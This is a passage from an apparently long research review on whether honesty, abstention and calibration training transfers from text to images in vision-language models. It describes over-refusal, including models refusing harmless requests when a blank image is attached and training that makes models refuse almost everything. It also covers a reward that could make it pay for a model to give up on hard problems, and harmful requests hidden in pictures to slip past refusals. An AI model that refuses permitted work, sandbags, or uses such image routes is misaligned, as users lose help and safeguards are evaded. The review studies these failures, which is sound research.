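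Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were nearly perfect. Smaller models often did much worse, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero. So at least some models can distinguish the two sources when asked, which suggests that confusion about sources doesn't fully explain why models accept false text. But these captions were not written to persuade, and the source was named in the question. A model that can distinguish its sources under those conditions may still present a user's claim as its own observation.

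The researchers then removed the labels that mark the picture and the caption in the prompt. All three models could still report what was in the picture, but when asked about the caption, two did little better than chance and one did worse. A picture is recognizable without a label, but an unlabelled caption looks like the rest of the text in the prompt. This suggests that models may be least reliable about where information came from when someone pastes an unlabelled sentence from a report into a long prompt.

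Some models favor the image when it conflicts with the text. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025), an earlier study of four 7-billion-parameter models, found that a contradictory image or caption almost always made models worse at reporting the other. The direction of the bias depended on the model. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption, while Qwen2.5-VL had trouble reporting the picture in two sets of very small images.

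Both studies include baselines in which the model gets only a picture or only a caption. These baselines measure how well the model reports one source when nothing contradicts it, but not whether it resists false claims in text. A matched text test would give the model two contradictory paragraphs with different labels and have it report the content of one. If the model mixed up the paragraphs as often as it mixes up a picture and a caption, its difficulty keeping sources apart would not be specific to images.

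## Experiments that train models to admit what they cannot see

No published study appears to have trained a model for honesty on text alone and scored its reports about images before and after, which would test carry-over directly. Damani and colleagues tested their calibrated model only on written questions, and researchers who want honest reports about images almost always train on images.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that train one model on several different sets of examples. These can show how far a model's habit of declining to answer extends beyond the cases it was trained on. Other experiments apply a training method designed for text to questions with pictures.

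### Training on blank and wrong pictures

Ahmed and colleagues collected questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video frames. They paired each question with the right image, a black image, and wrong images from the same domain and from another. They used 3,000 questions for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for the final test, and made sure that no test image or question wording appeared in training.

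Their method has two stages. The first trains only the projector, to match questions with their images. The model compares a question with five candidates, one of them right, and gives each a similarity score s. The loss is

−log [ exp(s₀/0.2) / Σ exp(sₖ/0.2) ],

where s₀ is the right image's score and the sum runs over all five. If the five scores are equal, the loss is log 5, and it comes close to zero only when the right image scores far above the rest. This stage involves no answers, so it can't teach the model what to write when an image is wrong. On its own it did harm, raising the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%.

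The second stage trains the model to say when an image can't support an answer, using 12,000 examples, four for each training question. With the right image, the target is the correct answer. With a black image, the target is a statement that the image is blank, and with a wrong image, a statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues kept the encoder and projector fixed and trained only a small set of added weights in the backbone.

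GPT-5.5 scored each reply using the question and a caption of the image the model had received. A reply to an unsuitable image counted as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or described what the image actually showed. Two people also labelled 420 replies without knowing GPT-5.5's verdicts, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.5 flagged 96% of the replies that people considered mirages, but people agreed with only 60% of its flags. The reported mirage rates are therefore probably too high.

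The researchers trained ten models in 15 runs, using several random seeds for some models. The models produced mirages for 45.0–88.2% of the unsuitable images before training and 2.9–18.1% afterwards. A second judge was given only the reply and also counted answers about the wrong image; by its ratings, the rates were 70–98% before and 3–19% after. The table shows averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

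| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage, black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirage, image from another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage, wrong image from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| False abstention, right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Most of the remaining mirages involve wrong images from the same domain, which people also find hard. The two labellers disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 black images.

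The training also led models to decline questions they had the right image for. This false abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. The most extreme case was an InternVL3-8B run that cut the mirage rate to 2.9%, the lowest of the 15 runs. The model then declined 44.3% of the questions it had the right image for, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

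Developers can adjust how readily a model declines to answer after it has been trained. In one Qwen run, Ahmed and colleagues lowered the score of the word that begins a refusal, and false abstention fell from 29.2% to 10.0% while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. When they compared two runs at equal rates of false abstention, the mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 percentage points. Much of the variation between runs therefore seems to come from how readily the model declines rather than how well it recognizes an unsuitable image.

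Instructing the untrained model to abstain also worked fairly well, bringing mirages down to 7.0%, but it raised false abstention to 38.0%. Training did better on both measures. Prompting for a direct answer doubled the untrained model's mirage rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%, but raised the trained model's only from 13.9% to 15.6%. This result is useful because GPT-5.2 did badly when OpenAI asked it for answers in a strict format.

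This result gives some reason to expect carry-over from text. The second stage changed only the backbone, the same part of the model that text training changes, and models still learned to decline. The encoder and projector must therefore already have been passing on enough information for the model to recognize most unsuitable images. The result doesn't show whether text examples can teach the backbone to use that information, but one of the controls provides evidence on that question.

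### Unanswerable questions about the right picture

In this control, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the unsuitable images with unanswerable questions. The model always received the right image and learned to decline in the same words as before, but the reason to decline was now in the question. If it had learned a general habit of checking whether a question can be answered, it should also have declined more often when the image was blank or wrong.

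The table gives mirage rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the development questions after training on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | All unsuitable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 44.7% |
| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Right images, plus unanswerable questions about them | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
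| Right and black images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 61.1% |
| Right images and wrong ones from the same domain | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 30.9% |
| Right images and wrong ones from other domains | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 41.1% |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 6.1% |

The model trained on unanswerable questions had a mirage rate of 77.3%, much higher than the untrained model's. Most of that increase came from the ordinary examples in the mix, since training on right images alone raised the rate to 96.4%. Compared with that, adding the unanswerable questions lowered the rate by 19 percentage points, about a fifth of the 90-point reduction from the full set of images. Two more seeds gave similar results.

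The improvement was 27 points on images from other domains but only 9 points on black images, even though a black image is the easiest to recognize. Perhaps the training taught the model to detect mismatches between questions and images. An unanswerable question about the right image and an ordinary question about the wrong image are both mismatches. A black image has no content for the question to conflict with, which would explain the smaller improvement.

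This control is still not a close test of text-only training. Every training example came with a suitable image, so the model could have learned that it only ever needs to check the wording. Text-only training wouldn't teach it that, and wouldn't include thousands of ordinary image questions that increase mirages. The control may therefore understate how much honesty would carry over from text. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how well the model learned to decline the unanswerable questions themselves, because if it learned even that poorly, it had little to carry over.

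Ahmed and colleagues also trained the model on LRV-Instruction, an existing dataset that includes questions with false premises, such as references to objects that aren't in the image. A model has to compare the question with the picture to reject a false premise, but this training did not work much better and did little to make the model object when the whole picture was wrong. The mirage rate was 73.9%, with 82.2% on black images.

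### Narrow lessons within images

Training can also carry over poorly from one kind of image to another. After practice with black images, the model never produced a mirage on a black image, but it still produced one on 91.6% of wrong images, almost as often as after training on right images alone. It had apparently learned to recognize black rectangles. A test that used only black images would have missed this failure.

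Training on wrong images from the same domain generalized better than training on wrong images from other domains. It reduced mirages on images from other domains to 5.0%, whereas training on other domains left mirages at 47.8% on images from the same domain. The harder examples may force the model to compare the details of the picture with the question, and a picture from another domain fails that comparison more obviously. A model trained on easy mismatches can succeed just by noticing that a question about an X-ray came with a street scene. The wrong images did not need careful selection. When Ahmed and colleagues picked them at random from the training set, the overall mirage rate was 5.8%, no worse than with the original selection.

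*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) found similarly uneven gains from changing a model's internal activity instead of training it. The change helped LLaVA-1.6 most when the image and question didn't match, and much less when the correct answer was missing from the options. OpenAI's GPT-5 likewise improved far more on missing charts than on badly posed questions.

The training did carry over well to domains left out of its second stage and to a separate benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues repeated that stage ten times, leaving out one domain each time, and the average mirage rate on the omitted domains was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for models trained with both stages on all ten. On the separate benchmark, MMStar, for which they built unsuitable images by another method, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy. But the training made no measurable difference on HallusionBench,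 which tests for errors about images that the model does receive.

The results for blur are more relevant to everyday honesty. The training included no blurred images, but the abstention rate of the model trained only with the second stage rose from 22.2% to 74.8% as Ahmed and colleagues blurred the right images. Practice with blank and wrong images had carried over, to some extent, to blurred ones. Whether the extra caution was warranted also depends on which blurred images the model could still read.

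*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers further evidence that honesty learned on one set of images can carry over to others. Its training method resembles R-Tuning's in using examples tailored to what a particular model does and doesn't know, but its questions come with pictures. The paper reports that the trained models also declined to answer when appropriate on datasets with unfamiliar images and facts.

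### Refusing everything

Work on teaching vision-language models to refuse goes back at least to *Drawing the Line* (2024), which reported much more accurate refusals with little loss of helpfulness. The training experiments on MoHoBench produced much larger effects, but those results are harder to interpret.

Zhu and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 pairs of responses to unanswerable questions about images, each pairing a good response that refused with a bad one that answered. To keep the models from refusing too much, they mixed in 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to models' answers about images. They tried supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, in which a model learns to copy the good responses, and forms of preference training, which also use the bad ones.

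Supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28.92% to 98.86% on 1,320 new unanswerable questions. But the average score for the reasons it gave fell from 6.99 to 3.10 out of 10. A score of 1 to 3 means the model gave no explanation, and 4 to 6 means the explanation was vague or inconsistent with the image.

Part of this fall could come from a change in which questions the score covers, because the graders score reasons only when a model refuses. Before training, the model refused fewer than a third of the questions, probably the ones where the problem was easiest to explain. Suppose the trained model still refused all of those and gave equally good reasons. The average for the newly refused questions would then be

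(98.86 × 3.10 − 28.92 × 6.99) / (98.86 − 28.92) = 1.5.

Even on this generous assumption, the model had learned to refuse about 70% of the questions without explaining why. A refusal without a reason does little to help someone decide whether to take another photograph or ask a different question.

It is also weak evidence of honesty because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Only the explanations in the test could reveal such a model, and they got worse.

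As a partial check that the models had not simply stopped answering, Zhu and colleagues also tested them on MMMU, a set of answerable exam questions with images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.85 before supervised fine-tuning and 49.83 after, so it was still answering questions. In another experiment, they trained models only on photographs from one collection and tested them on another. After training with DPO (direct preference optimization), a preference method, the same model refused 99.91% of the unanswerable questions, the highest rate in the experiment. But its MMMU score fell to 17.03, which is lower than random guessing would earn on mostly multiple-choice questions.

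A normal MMMU score doesn't rule out blanket refusal either, because MMMU's exam questions are very different from MoHoBench's questions about elephants and blizzards. A model could learn to answer exam questions and refuse every casual question about a photograph. To check for this, the evaluation would also need answerable questions about the same photographs, written in the same style.

Preference training sometimes preserved the quality of the explanations. With DPO, InternVL2.5-2B's refusal rate rose from 14.32% to 89.47%, and its score for reasons rose slightly, from 6.52 to 6.75. With supervised fine-tuning, it refused more often (98.71%) but scored only 3.56 for its reasons. The DPO result shows that a model can refuse often and still give good reasons. Results for the other models were less favourable, so this advantage is not reliable.

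*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) provides a better check against blanket refusal. Its benchmark, VAD-R, has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs, so a model that always declines would be right only half the time. He and Chen also removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable. On the earlier benchmark from *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, a classifier that received no image was right 90% of the time about whether a question was answerable. On VAD-R, after the predictable questions were removed, a similar classifier was right 48% of the time, no better than chance.

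The wording of benchmark questions matters when testing whether honesty training carries over from text to images. A model could learn from text alone which questions sound unanswerable. If the wording reveals which questions can't be answered, the model would then appear to have become more honest about images without looking at any.

He and Chen trained models to write a single letter before each reply, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, and then to give a reason and a final response consistent with that letter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made the right choice 59.33% of the time before training and 88.67% afterwards. Because the test had equal numbers of both kinds of question, the trained model's rates of correct answering and correct abstention must add up to about 177%, so it can't have declined more than 23% of the answerable questions. Unlike the refusal rates on MoHoBench, this result can't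 come from refusing everything. But the training and test questions came from the same source and went through the same filters, and the training examples, like the others in this field, included pictures.

### Teaching confidence with noisy objects

A model that states its confidence can be honest about a poor picture without having to choose between answering and declining. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, tried to teach this by spoiling part of each picture. If a question was about a steak, they used image-recognition software to find the steak and covered it with random speckle, leaving the plate and background clear. They set the number of steps of added noise by the confidence they wanted the model to state:

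steps = maximum × (1 − confidence/100).

The training data paired an unaltered image of a steak with 100% confidence and the noisiest version with 0%. The model first learned to state these confidence levels, then underwent preference training that favoured stating the target confidence c over stating 100 − c.

The location of the noise mattered. Calibration did not improve when Zhao and colleagues spread the noise over the whole image, or when they ran the same training on the original images without noise. In this experiment, at least, the model needed examples in which the relevant object was hard to see, and general practice at stating confidence was not enough.

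The gains in calibration were modest for some models. On questions about whether an object is in a picture, Qwen2-VL-7B's expected calibration error fell from 0.412 to 0.405 in the easiest version of the test and from 0.477 to 0.395 in the hardest. Phi-3.5-Vision's fell from 0.180 to 0.095 in the easiest version. The paper also reports large gains in accuracy, which it measures by whether the answer with the highest stated confidence is correct. These gains are hard to interpret because Qwen2-VL-7B started at 4–11% on yes/no questions, where guessing would get about half right.

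One likely reason for the modest results is that the target confidence reflects the amount of noise, not the model's chance of being right. If a model can still recognize a half-obscured steak 95% of the time, teaching it to state 50% makes it underconfident. The preference training is also flawed at a target of 50%, where the preferred and rejected answers are identical. The method teaches a model to report how noisy an object is, which is useful, but it doesn't teach calibration.

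### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

A model can get a geometry problem wrong because it misread an angle in the drawing or because it made a mistake in the algebra. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train models to state a separate confidence for each. The model describes the picture, reasons about the problem, gives its answer and then rates both its visual confidence v and its reasoning confidence r. Their method combines these as

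Φ = 2vr / (v + r).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two values. If a model's confidence is 1 for its algebra (r) but 0.2 for the drawing (v), the combined confidence is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6.

Training the combined confidence is straightforward because researchers know whether the answer is right. They don't know whether the description of the picture is right, so Xiao and colleagues estimate how far the model can trust its own perception. They hide 80% of the picture and measure how much the model's predictions change, since a description that hardly depends on the picture is probably a guess. They also measure how undecided the model is between different next words. The estimate s is high when hiding the picture makes a big difference and the model is decided in its choice of words. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for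 a wrong one, the reward is

y − 2(Φ − y)² − 0.4(v − s)².

Apart from the last term, this is the reward that Damani and colleagues used for text, but with twice the weight on calibration. The extra weight removes the guarantee that a model does best by trying to answer correctly. If a model has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward from the first two terms is 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. A model could therefore gain, in principle, by giving up on hard problems. Accuracy rose during training, so this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in practice.

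Xiao and colleagues compared their method with several devised for text, retraining all of them on the same 12,000 visual problems. Damani and colleagues' method was the strongest of the text methods. The table gives averages over 13 benchmarks.

| Model and training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no extra training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, best method from text | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
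| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, best method from text | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

The method from text did well, but much of its apparent gain in calibration came from the model getting more answers right. Assuming the 4B model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence fell by 7 percentage points, from about 94% before training to 87% after, while its accuracy rose by 19 points. The improvement in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is better evidence of a real change. The untrained model's confidence barely separated them, while the trained model's did so moderately well.

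VL-Calibration's further improvement came mainly from two additions to training. When Xiao and colleagues split the confidence in two but kept the text method's reward, ECE hardly changed (0.164, compared with 0.167). It fell to 0.121 when they added an estimate of how well the model could see, and to 0.098 when they also penalized the visually uncertain parts of wrong answers more heavily. Higher accuracy explains little of the improvement, since accuracy was only 2.3 points higher for the 4B model. These results support the view that a model has to learn the limits of its vision from images. However, the researchers' estimate measures those limits only roughly. It separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, with Gemini 3 Pro judging which descriptions were correct.

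The researchers applied the text training method directly to thousands of visual problems, so its success does not show that training in text carries over to images. A model trained with that method only on text might state its confidence about pictures no more accurately than before.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the pictures from one set of mathematics problems and recorded the average confidence of three versions of the 4B model.

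| Training | Picture present | Picture missing |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 92.6% | 69.8% |
| Text method, retrained on visual problems | 93.7% | 53.2% |
| VL-Calibration | 83.4% | 21.8% |

The text method lowered confidence on problems with missing pictures by 17 points, although its reward didn't address them, so calibration spread modestly to a new situation. But a model that is 53% confident about an angle in a drawing it never received is still far from honest. VL-Calibration did much better, perhaps because its reward depends on comparing the picture with a mostly hidden version of it. The right confidence level isn't necessarily zero, since some problems may be solvable from their wording or by a lucky guess.

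### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

If a model notices partway through a problem that it has misread the drawing, its confidence should change. Yang and colleagues also tested whether confidence responds to the written reasoning in the 4B versions of Qwen3-VL and VL-Calibration, by hiding that reasoning before the model stated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to three quarters of the reasoning, then rose again when they hid all of it.

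The researchers next searched the models' solutions for expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of the untrained model's solutions and 57.2% of those by the model trained with VL-Calibration. The researchers stopped the solution just before and just after each expression of doubt and asked for the model's confidence in its final answer. In the untrained model, confidence changed by no more than 2 percentage points in 78.5% of cases. Larger changes were more common in the trained model, but its confidence did not consistently fall.

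A doubt needn't always lower confidence, because a model that rechecks its work may find and fix a mistake. The experiment with hidden reasoning is harder to explain this way. Yang and colleagues summarize it with a score, which is the model's average confidence when its reasoning is visible minus its average confidence when the reasoning is hidden. The table shows this score on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged over ten benchmarks.

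| Model | ECE | Effect of seeing its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 |

After training, the models were much better calibrated, but on average they were slightly less confident when they could see their reasoning than when they couldn't. Yang and colleagues also showed the models pairs of solutions that were identical except for one planted error. On average, the models were only 5 to 8 points more confident in the solution without the error, and training reduced this difference at both model sizes. Errors in the description of the picture generally changed their confidence the least.

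These findings are compatible with the large drop in confidence when Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures. The trained model may estimate its chance of being right from the picture and the question before it works out an answer, and so be less confident when the picture is missing or the problem looks hard. This estimate is honest in a limited sense, but a user who relies on it to judge a particular answer would not learn that the model had misread the drawing.

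This weakness probably isn't specific to images. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping the answer barely changed the confidence that text-only models stated. Calibration training in text could therefore also teach a model to base its confidence on how hard a question looks. If this is what carries over to images, the model's stated confidence will be only as reliable as its ability to judge how likely it is to misread a picture.

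## The parallel case of refusing harmful requests

Researchers have tested carry-over from text to images more directly for refusing harmful requests than for honesty. They have trained models on text alone to refuse, then measured how the models respond to pictures. The results are relevant to honesty because refusing a request and admitting ignorance both require the backbone to withhold the answer the user asked for.

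The analogy is limited because a model should decline for different reasons in the two cases. Refusing requires it to recognize a topic, such as weapons, while honesty requires it to judge whether the evidence is enough to answer the question, which depends on the question as well as the picture. Poor image quality also affects the two differently. A model that can't make out the gun in a blurred photograph has no reason to refuse, but it has good reason to say that it can't tell what the photograph shows. Either behavior could therefore carry over from text without the other.

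### Two results from 2024

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 pictures in seven categories, including guns, knives, alcohol and bloody scenes. They had a model write a caption for each picture with roughly the same meaning. They then asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content of the pictures and of the captions, and also gave the captions to each model's text-only backbone. The table shows refusal rates averaged over the seven categories.

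| Model | Backbone, captions | Vision-language model, captions | Vision-language model, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

Image training had hardly changed how often the models refused text, so they could still refuse, but the pictures didn't trigger refusals. LLaVA-1.6 could probably recognize what the pictures showed, because a model from the same family wrote the captions. Some of the refusals would have been pointless, since describing a man drinking a beer does little harm, but the gap between captions and pictures was just as wide for guns, where Qwen-VL-Chat refused 87% of the captions and 6% of the pictures.

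Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) got a much more encouraging result in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They started with two finished vision-language models and trained only the backbones with unlearning, which makes harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, while penalizing changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses, as judged by a safety classifier.

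| Model and training | Text requests | Picture and text, first test set | Picture and text, second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unlearning from text | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unlearning with images | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, before | 12.2% | 54.9% | 40.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, unlearning from text | 5.9% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
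| LLaVA-1.6-7B, unlearning with images | 10.1% | 26.8% | 20.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that adding image data has no benefit and makes training take about six times as long. The claim of no benefit is too strong, because the harmful images came from a small dataset containing only pictures of written text, while the text-only training used a broader set of harmful requests. They acknowledge that the image data covered less. When they used ordinary fine-tuning on a more varied set of images, the rate of harmful responses came within about 5 percentage points of the text-only results on all three tests.

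### Do the results conflict?

The two studies measured different things. A plain description of a knife would probably count against a model in the first study but not in the second, which tested whether models gave harmful help.

They also differed in where the harmful meaning was. In the first study, it was entirely in the pictures, while in the second, the accompanying text often revealed it. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a safety classifier to judge four existing benchmarks with and without their pictures. In the benchmark that was the source of the second test set in the table above, the classifier judged 65.4% of the picture-and-text pairs harmful, and 65.0% harmful from the text alone, so a model could have refused nearly all the harmful pairs without looking at the pictures.

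This explanation works less well for the first test set. Some of its questions refer only to "the objects in the image", yet unlearning from text cut harmful responses from 76% to 8%. Either the text training carried over to pictures, or the models became more likely to refuse questions worded like that.

The order of training also differed. The backbones tested by Xu and colleagues had learned to refuse before they received any images, while Chakraborty and colleagues trained models that could already read images. Xu and colleagues also gave a backbone extra safety training in text before training it on images, and it refused only 3–11% of the harmful pictures, depending on the category. This suggests that text training works better when it comes after image training, but neither study changed the order while keeping everything else the same. That experiment would be worth running for honesty,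 since developers can choose when to do the training.

The one near-direct comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, who used their own pictures to test a model trained by unlearning. The model refused about 13% of them, which is better than 1% but far from a solution. They describe the method as text unlearning but label it with the name Chakraborty and colleagues gave to the version trained with images, so it isn't clear which version they tested.

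### When only the picture reveals the harm

Hu and colleagues then built a benchmark of 2,241 question-image pairs in which the question is harmless by itself but worrying alongside the image. They fine-tuned finished vision-language models on either text or image-text examples, so the text training came last, as it had for Chakraborty and colleagues. The table shows how often the models responded safely, by refusing or giving a warning.

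| Model | Before | After text training | After image-text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% |

On the older benchmarks, the same text training had brought all three models to at least 95%. This contrast explains much of the apparent conflict between the 2024 results, because text training looks sufficient when the words reveal the harm. But text training also carried over partly to pictures, producing 83% of the gain from image-text training for Qwen2-VL-7B, half for LLaVA-1.5-7B and under a third for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

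Qwen2-VL may have done better because more of a picture's meaning reaches its backbone in a form it can use. Hu and colleagues did not test this, but an experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the idea. They trained a model so that its internal vectors for a picture resembled those for the picture's caption, without giving it any examples of refusing pictures. The model refused about 21% of the harmful pictures, while its backbone refused 34% of the captions. The model also received related text with each picture, which may have helped, but it still did better than LLaVA-1.5 when that text was removed. If honesty works the same way, honesty training in text should carry over better to models that represent images well.

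Like MoHoBench, this benchmark can't detect excessive caution, because every pair in it is unsafe. Most of Qwen2-VL's safe responses after text training were warnings, and its score on a general image benchmark fell from 57.7 to 51.1. When Hu and colleagues tried text unlearning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model repeated itself and scored zero on two general benchmarks. A model in that state gives few harmful answers only because it gives few useful answers at all. Chakraborty and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs, so the damage may depend on how the training is done.

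When Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures with captions in 200 of the pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of safe responses rose only from 16% to 22.5%, and InternVL2.5-8B's fell from 17% to 11.5%. Even with the scene described in words, these models usually failed to connect a harmless question with a dangerous situation. Without this text-only comparison, one might have blamed the whole failure on poor transfer from text to images, so tests of honesty need the same comparison.

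### Newer models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measured refusals in ten newer models. They took 472 harmful requests that models reliably refuse in text and presented each one in several ways. In some versions, the question was neutral and the harmful content was only in the picture, either as a scene or as written words. The table gives results for five of the models.

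| Model | Harmful text, no picture | Neutral question, harmful scene | Neutral question, harmful words in picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking version | 98.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Some models now refuse harmful requests that include pictures almost as reliably as harmful requests in text alone. Developers may have trained them on such pictures, so the refusal rates can't show how much of this behavior carried over from training on text.

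In the last two columns, all ten models refused more often when the picture contained harmful words than when it showed a harmful scene, although the backbone received both as images. This may be because written words state the harm more plainly. But if refusal learned from text transfers more easily to pictures of text, honesty might too, and a model could be more honest about a scanned letter than about a photograph.

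Refusal rates also depend heavily on the task. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, asked five models to caption unsafe pictures, and the refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 22.9%. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest rate, but it refused 93.4% of harmful scenes when Li and colleagues asked it for steps to carry out the activity shown. Captioning a picture is usually less harmful than giving instructions, so a low rate isn't necessarily a failure, and neither are the very low rates for pictures in 2024. D'Incà and colleagues raised the rates by steering the models with a direction computed from text alone, which suggests that refusals of text and of images use some of the same internal mechanisms.

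A model's answer format can matter as much as its input. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models refused 78.0% of one set of unsafe requests when they had to answer a question about the picture, but only 9.7% when they had to mark where something was. Training raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%. Refusals in question-and-answer form increased even with a version of the training that included none. Answer format also affected GPT-5.2's honesty about missing charts.

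A model can recognize what is in a picture and still respond wrongly. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text, but 53.3% when it was in the picture. In the 200 failures they read, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous element in 37% and responded to it without recognizing the risk in 63%. In one case, it correctly identified a "mechanical item" as a firearm and then gave the advice requested. The equivalent failure of honesty would be to remark that a scan is blurred and then give a confident diagnosis from it, which more training in reading images would not fix.

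Models have the same problem with speech. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *VoxSafeBench* that models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text when the words themselves were harmful. Older audio models varied more. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 1% of harmful requests in text and 5% in speech, while Typhoon-audio failed to refuse 56% and 80%. But the models Wang and colleagues tested often answered as usual when only the voice or background sound signalled a risk, such as when a child asked how to change a ceiling light bulb. The leading models could generally identify these cues when asked, and they responded appropriately when the cues were written down.

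### Refusing because there is a picture

A model can also become more cautious just because an image is attached. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models harmless written requests, with and without a blank image. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | Ordinary requests, without → with blank image | Harmless requests on sensitive topics, without → with blank image |
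|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

Three of the models refused far more of the sensitive requests when the blank image was included, even though it contained no information about the request. Telling them to ignore the image reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 points. The image also reduced harmful responses to truly harmful requests by 5 to 18 points, which would have looked like an improvement in a test with only harmful requests.

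Safety training with images can cause this kind of caution. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that, after such training, refused 18% of safe instructions given as text alone, 33% when they came with a suitable safe picture, and 42% when they came with a white one. In the same study, safety training on text alone had little effect on the models' general abilities.

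Honesty training could likewise make a model decline more questions just because they come with a picture. Asking answerable questions about pictures would show the extra refusals, but some of those could come from trouble reading the picture. A cleaner test would attach a blank image to questions the model can answer from the text alone. If it declines more often with the blank image than without it, the cause is the image's presence, not a lack of evidence.

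## What probes and steering show inside the models

When a model describes an outcome that a wall hid from view, it may have failed to detect that the outcome was hidden, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Honesty training in text is more likely to help in the second case. To tell the two apart, researchers train probes on the model's internal activity and steer the model by adding a chosen direction to that activity. Steering with a direction learned from text has made models refuse more unsafe pictures, so a similar method might also get them to admit uncertainty.

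### Training a probe on wording and testing it on videos

Pramono and colleagues tried this with their pairs of answerable and unanswerable physics cases. To train a probe on wording, they used two questions about the same complete video. One was an ordinary question, such as where a ball on a seesaw ended up, and the other was impossible, such as what the colour red weighs. They ran both through the model and recorded its internal activity at one layer as a vector, h. From this the probe calculates

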